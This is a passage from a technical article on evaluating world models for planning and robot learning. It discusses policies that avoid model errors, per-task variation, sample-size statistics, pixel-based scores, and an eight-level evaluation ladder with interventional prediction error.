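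### Policies that avoid the model's errors

A policy trained inside a model can also earn a high return by avoiding situations that the model gets wrong. Eysenbach and colleagues noted in 2021 that an agent may act in ways that don't expose an inaccurate model's errors. This is one form of *co-adaptation*, in which a policy becomes suited to its model's faults.

Whether testing a policy in the real environment exposes a world model's error depends on the error's direction. Suppose a Pong model mispredicts what happens when the ball hits the edge of the paddle. If it shows the ball bouncing back when the ball would really go past, the policy learns to rely on edge hits and loses points in real games. If it shows the ball going past when the ball would really bounce back, the policy learns to use the middle of the paddle and can still win real games, so the error goes unnoticed.

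Kieto's world model, for example, reproduced only 17% of the real game's stuns, and heroes died 2.4 times as often in the real game as in the model. Kieto's policy won mostly by attacking towers across the map, which the model predicted much better. It stunned an enemy before only 7% of its kills, compared with 26% for its opponent. Its 70% win rate shows that the model was good enough for a policy to learn this style of play, but not that the model could train or evaluate a policy that relies on fighting.

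None of this matters to a developer who wants only that one policy. Anyone who wants to use the model again can test it with a policy that has never trained in it, as Reka does with the frozen policies in WorldModelGym. A single outside policy may also happen to avoid the model's errors, so using several that behave differently is better. Yu and colleagues suggest including the policies that produced the training data; weak, medium and strong fixed policies; policies that behave unlike the data; and policies optimised inside the model.

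The 2026 survey *World Models* argues that nobody can judge a world model's value separately from how a policy learns from it. That is true if the model's purpose is to train policies. If its purpose is to test finished policies, evaluators can avoid the problem by using frozen policies, which don't learn from the model.

### One task reveals little about another

With DINO-WM models, the planner lost 52% of its solved problems in the two-room task but none on PushT or in a maze. With LeWM, it lost 47% on Reacher but only 7% on TwoRoom. Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the loss ranged from 0% to 68%.

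Xu and colleagues found equally large differences in Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts a robot's actions, the resulting images and a value for the outcome. They tested it on four sets of tasks in the LIBERO simulator, using action sequences with known outcomes, and counted a value above 0.5 as a prediction of success.

| Set of tasks | Failures rated as successes | Successes rated as failures |
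|---|---|---|
| Goal | 79% | 31% |
| Spatial | 66% | 37% |
| Object | 55% | 57% |
| LIBERO-10 | 3% | 99.7% |

The middle column averages 50%, which describes LIBERO-10 very badly. The model predicted failure almost every time in LIBERO-10, so someone who looked only at that column might wrongly think it was excellent at recognising failures there. A repaired model can also predict failure almost every time, so a tester has to check its predictions for successful actions too.

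For the repair, Xu and colleagues added altered demonstrations from the Goal tasks only. The model became better at distinguishing success from failure on the Goal tasks and, to a lesser extent, on the Spatial and Object tasks, but hardly improved on LIBERO-10.

The remedy is to report each task separately, choose tasks that models can fail for different reasons, and keep some hidden until the final test. Even then, the results support claims only about similar tasks.

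### Small samples

Suppose a robot succeeds in 30 of 50 trials. The standard error of its 60% success rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.069$$

so the 95% confidence interval is 60% ± 13.6 points, or about 46% to 74%. When two models have 50 trials each, the standard error of the difference between them is about 10 points, and a lead of less than 19 points could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 60% and 65%, a tester would need almost 1,500 trials per model.

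Many robot studies run few real trials. *PlayWorld* (2026) ran 20 for each policy, and a 60% success rate from 20 trials has a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 81%. Its world model's estimates still had a correlation of 0.88 with the real results, and since noise usually lowers a correlation, the true agreement may be closer. *PAVXploreRL* (2026) used ten real trials per task and reports that an existing video model, Ctrl-World, often predicted success when the real robot failed. Ten trials per task are too few to measure the size of that overestimate precisely.

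Testing both models from the same starting positions makes a comparison more precise without requiring more trials. Suppose that in 50 shared starts, both models succeed 25 times, both fail 15 times, only A succeeds 8 times and only B succeeds twice. A succeeds in 66% of trials and B in 54%. Treating the trials as unrelated gives this 12-point lead a standard error of 9.7 points, but pairing them by starting position reduces it to 6.1.

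Choosing the best of many versions adds another error, because the winner has usually been lucky. The version that looked best before Kieto's retraining process won 45% of the games used to choose it, but only 34% of new ones. Reporting results from trials that played no part in any choice avoids this error, but can take many trials. Kieto's process used about 46,000 real games, most of them to select versions of the policy. A robot would need 32 days without a break to run that many one-minute trials.

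Testers can also learn more from each trial than whether it succeeded. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tests whether a world model reproduces the cause and stage of a policy's failure, and the scene changes that turn success into failure. Seven world models fell well short on these tests.

### The case for pixel and perceptual scores

Scores such as PSNR and FVD avoid many of these problems. They cost little because they need only recordings, with no planner or reward. A robot trial may produce a single success or failure, while a recording of a hundred frames allows a hundred comparisons. These comparisons aren't independent, but they can reveal small differences between models that 50 robot trials would miss. The same score also works for any task.

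Video-prediction scores are good at exposing gross failures. Yu and colleagues consider prediction of recorded videos a valuable sanity check, since a model that can't do this at all is less likely to be useful for anything harder. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) gives an example from LIBERO's Object tasks. A video model that had not been trained on those tasks had an FVD of 233, and training a robot policy inside it raised the policy's success by only 0.8%. Two versions trained on relevant data predicted better, and policy training inside them raised success by 13.8% and 33.4%. Choosing by FVD would have correctly ruled out the worst model.

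Pixel scores are less useful for finding the errors that affect a decision. Liu and Tang studied 44 combinations of Atari model and data. Frames around rewards and game endings had slightly less pixel error than other frames, but replacing them with the real frames removed a median of 70% of the error in predicted return. Replacing the same number of frames, chosen for their large pixel errors, removed 15%, slightly less than replacing frames at random. These results compare errors within a forecast, so a model with lower pixel error overall may still predict returns better.

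If a model's only purpose is to generate video, poor results on control-based tests don't count against it. Its developer should measure image quality, agreement with the prompt and plausible physics.

### Yu and colleagues' ladder

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated?* sorts existing tests into eight levels by how directly they show that a model is useful for decisions.

| Level | Question | Typical measure |
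|---|---|---|
| 0. Visual plausibility | Does the video look real? | FVD, human preference |
| 1. Recorded futures | Does it match what happened in a recording? | PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS |
| 2. Meaning | Does it match the instruction and scene? | Ratings by a vision-language model |
| 3. Physical plausibility | Do objects persist and move believably? | Questions about physics |
| 4. Controllability | Does a different action cause the right change? | Position errors after chosen actions |
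| 5. Outcomes | Does it predict reward or success? | Accuracy of predicted success |
| 6. Policy evaluation | Does it rank policies correctly? | Correlation with real results |
| 7. Better decisions | Does using it improve planning or a policy? | Real gain in success or return |

Yu and colleagues argue that papers often claim more than their tests show, for example by using FVD to support a claim that a model can evaluate policies. Many papers on robot learning report the final policy's success but assess the world model itself mainly with level 1 scores, so the success may come from the reward model or the choice of training data instead. Yu and colleagues say this mismatch between claims and tests recurs, but they don't count how often, and they accept that many of the tests are appropriate for narrower claims.

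One suggestion is for developers to state exactly what a model is for, including the tasks, the kind of policy, the form of the actions, the time horizon and the intended use. For example, a developer might state that a model ranks versions of one pick-and-place policy, controlled by gripper positions, over eight-second episodes. A high correlation from a matching test would support that claim, but it wouldn't support using the model to train a new policy.

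#### Interventional prediction error

For level 4, they propose a measure called *interventional prediction error*:

$$\text{IPE} = \mathbb{E}_{(h,a)\sim\mathcal{Q}}\left[d\left(\Phi(\hat{\tau}),\, \Phi(\tau)\right)\right]$$

The tester picks a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of pairs, each with a starting history *h* and an action sequence *a*. For each pair, $\hat{\tau}$ is the predicted future and τ is what really happens when the agent takes those actions. The function Φ extracts the details that matter for the task, such as a ball's position, and *d* measures how far apart Φ($\hat{\tau}$) and Φ(τ) are.

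Ordinary pixel error is a special case where $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only recorded actions, Φ keeps every pixel, and *d* is the mean squared difference. The formula therefore lets us improve on pixel error in two separate ways, by testing other actions and by measuring only relevant details.

The Pong model described earlier always moves the paddle up, so its predicted paddle is eight pixels too high whenever the real one goes down. The real paddle went down in one recording out of ten, so if Φ extracts the paddle's position, the average error on the recordings is 0.8 pixels. The average error rises to 4 pixels if the tester chooses up and down equally often.

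The measure can favour the wrong model in random environments. Suppose a ball is equally likely to end up 10 pixels to the left or right of centre. A perfect model predicts each side half the time and is 20 pixels off in half the cases, so its average squared error is 200. A model that always predicts the centre has a squared error of only 100. Squared distance therefore favours averages even when Φ is a position instead of an image. Comparing the predicted and real probabilities of each outcome would avoid this.

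The test also requires taking different actions from the same starting state. This is easy in a simulator but hard on a real robot, where researchers can only approximate the starting state by carefully resetting the scene.

#### Does the order of the levels hold?

Yu and colleagues say that the levels are not strictly ordered, and several results support this. V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel plan without generating video, so they can do well at level 7 without any score at level 0. A value-equivalent model can predict the right value even when its picture of the scene is wrong. In World-in-World, Stable Video Diffusion improved object recognition and navigation although it couldn't take the agent's actions as input.

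If a benchmark has to produce a single number, they suggest giving a model zero unless it passes levels 4, 5 and 6. Stable Video Diffusion would fail at level 4 and score zero, even though it helped the agent in that last case. The rule is still reasonable if the number is meant to measure how well a model predicts the results of actions.

Level 7 also combines uses that need separate tests. In WorldArena, a model's success as a source of training data barely predicted its success as a planner. A more direct test is also not always more informative. A small gain in success rate measured over 50 trials may be weaker evidence than a precise measurement at level 4, so the width of the confidence interval matters as well as the level.

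The following table adapts Yu and colleagues' list of claims and evidence, and adds checks for the faults described above.

| Claimed use | Test that would support it | Check against a misleading result |
|---|---|---|
| Generating video | Image quality, agreement with the prompt, physical plausibility | Use scenes that are not in the training data |
| Predicting the effects of actions | Try several action sequences from the same state and compare with the real results | Include actions that are rare in the recordings |
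| Guiding exploration | Measure how much the agent discovers or learns | Use the real environment as the predictor, with the same novelty measure |
| Planning | Carry out the plans and measure real success | Run the same planner with the true simulator, and the agent without a model |
| Ranking policies | Compare results in the model with real trials | Include policies of other designs and policies that often fail |
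| Training a policy | Measure the improvement in real trials | Report the exploitability gap and use fresh trials for the final result |
| Generating training data | Train the same learner with and without the generated data | Keep the training budget equal |
| Providing features for control | Plan with the features, or recover physical states from them | Compare with other features, using the same planner |
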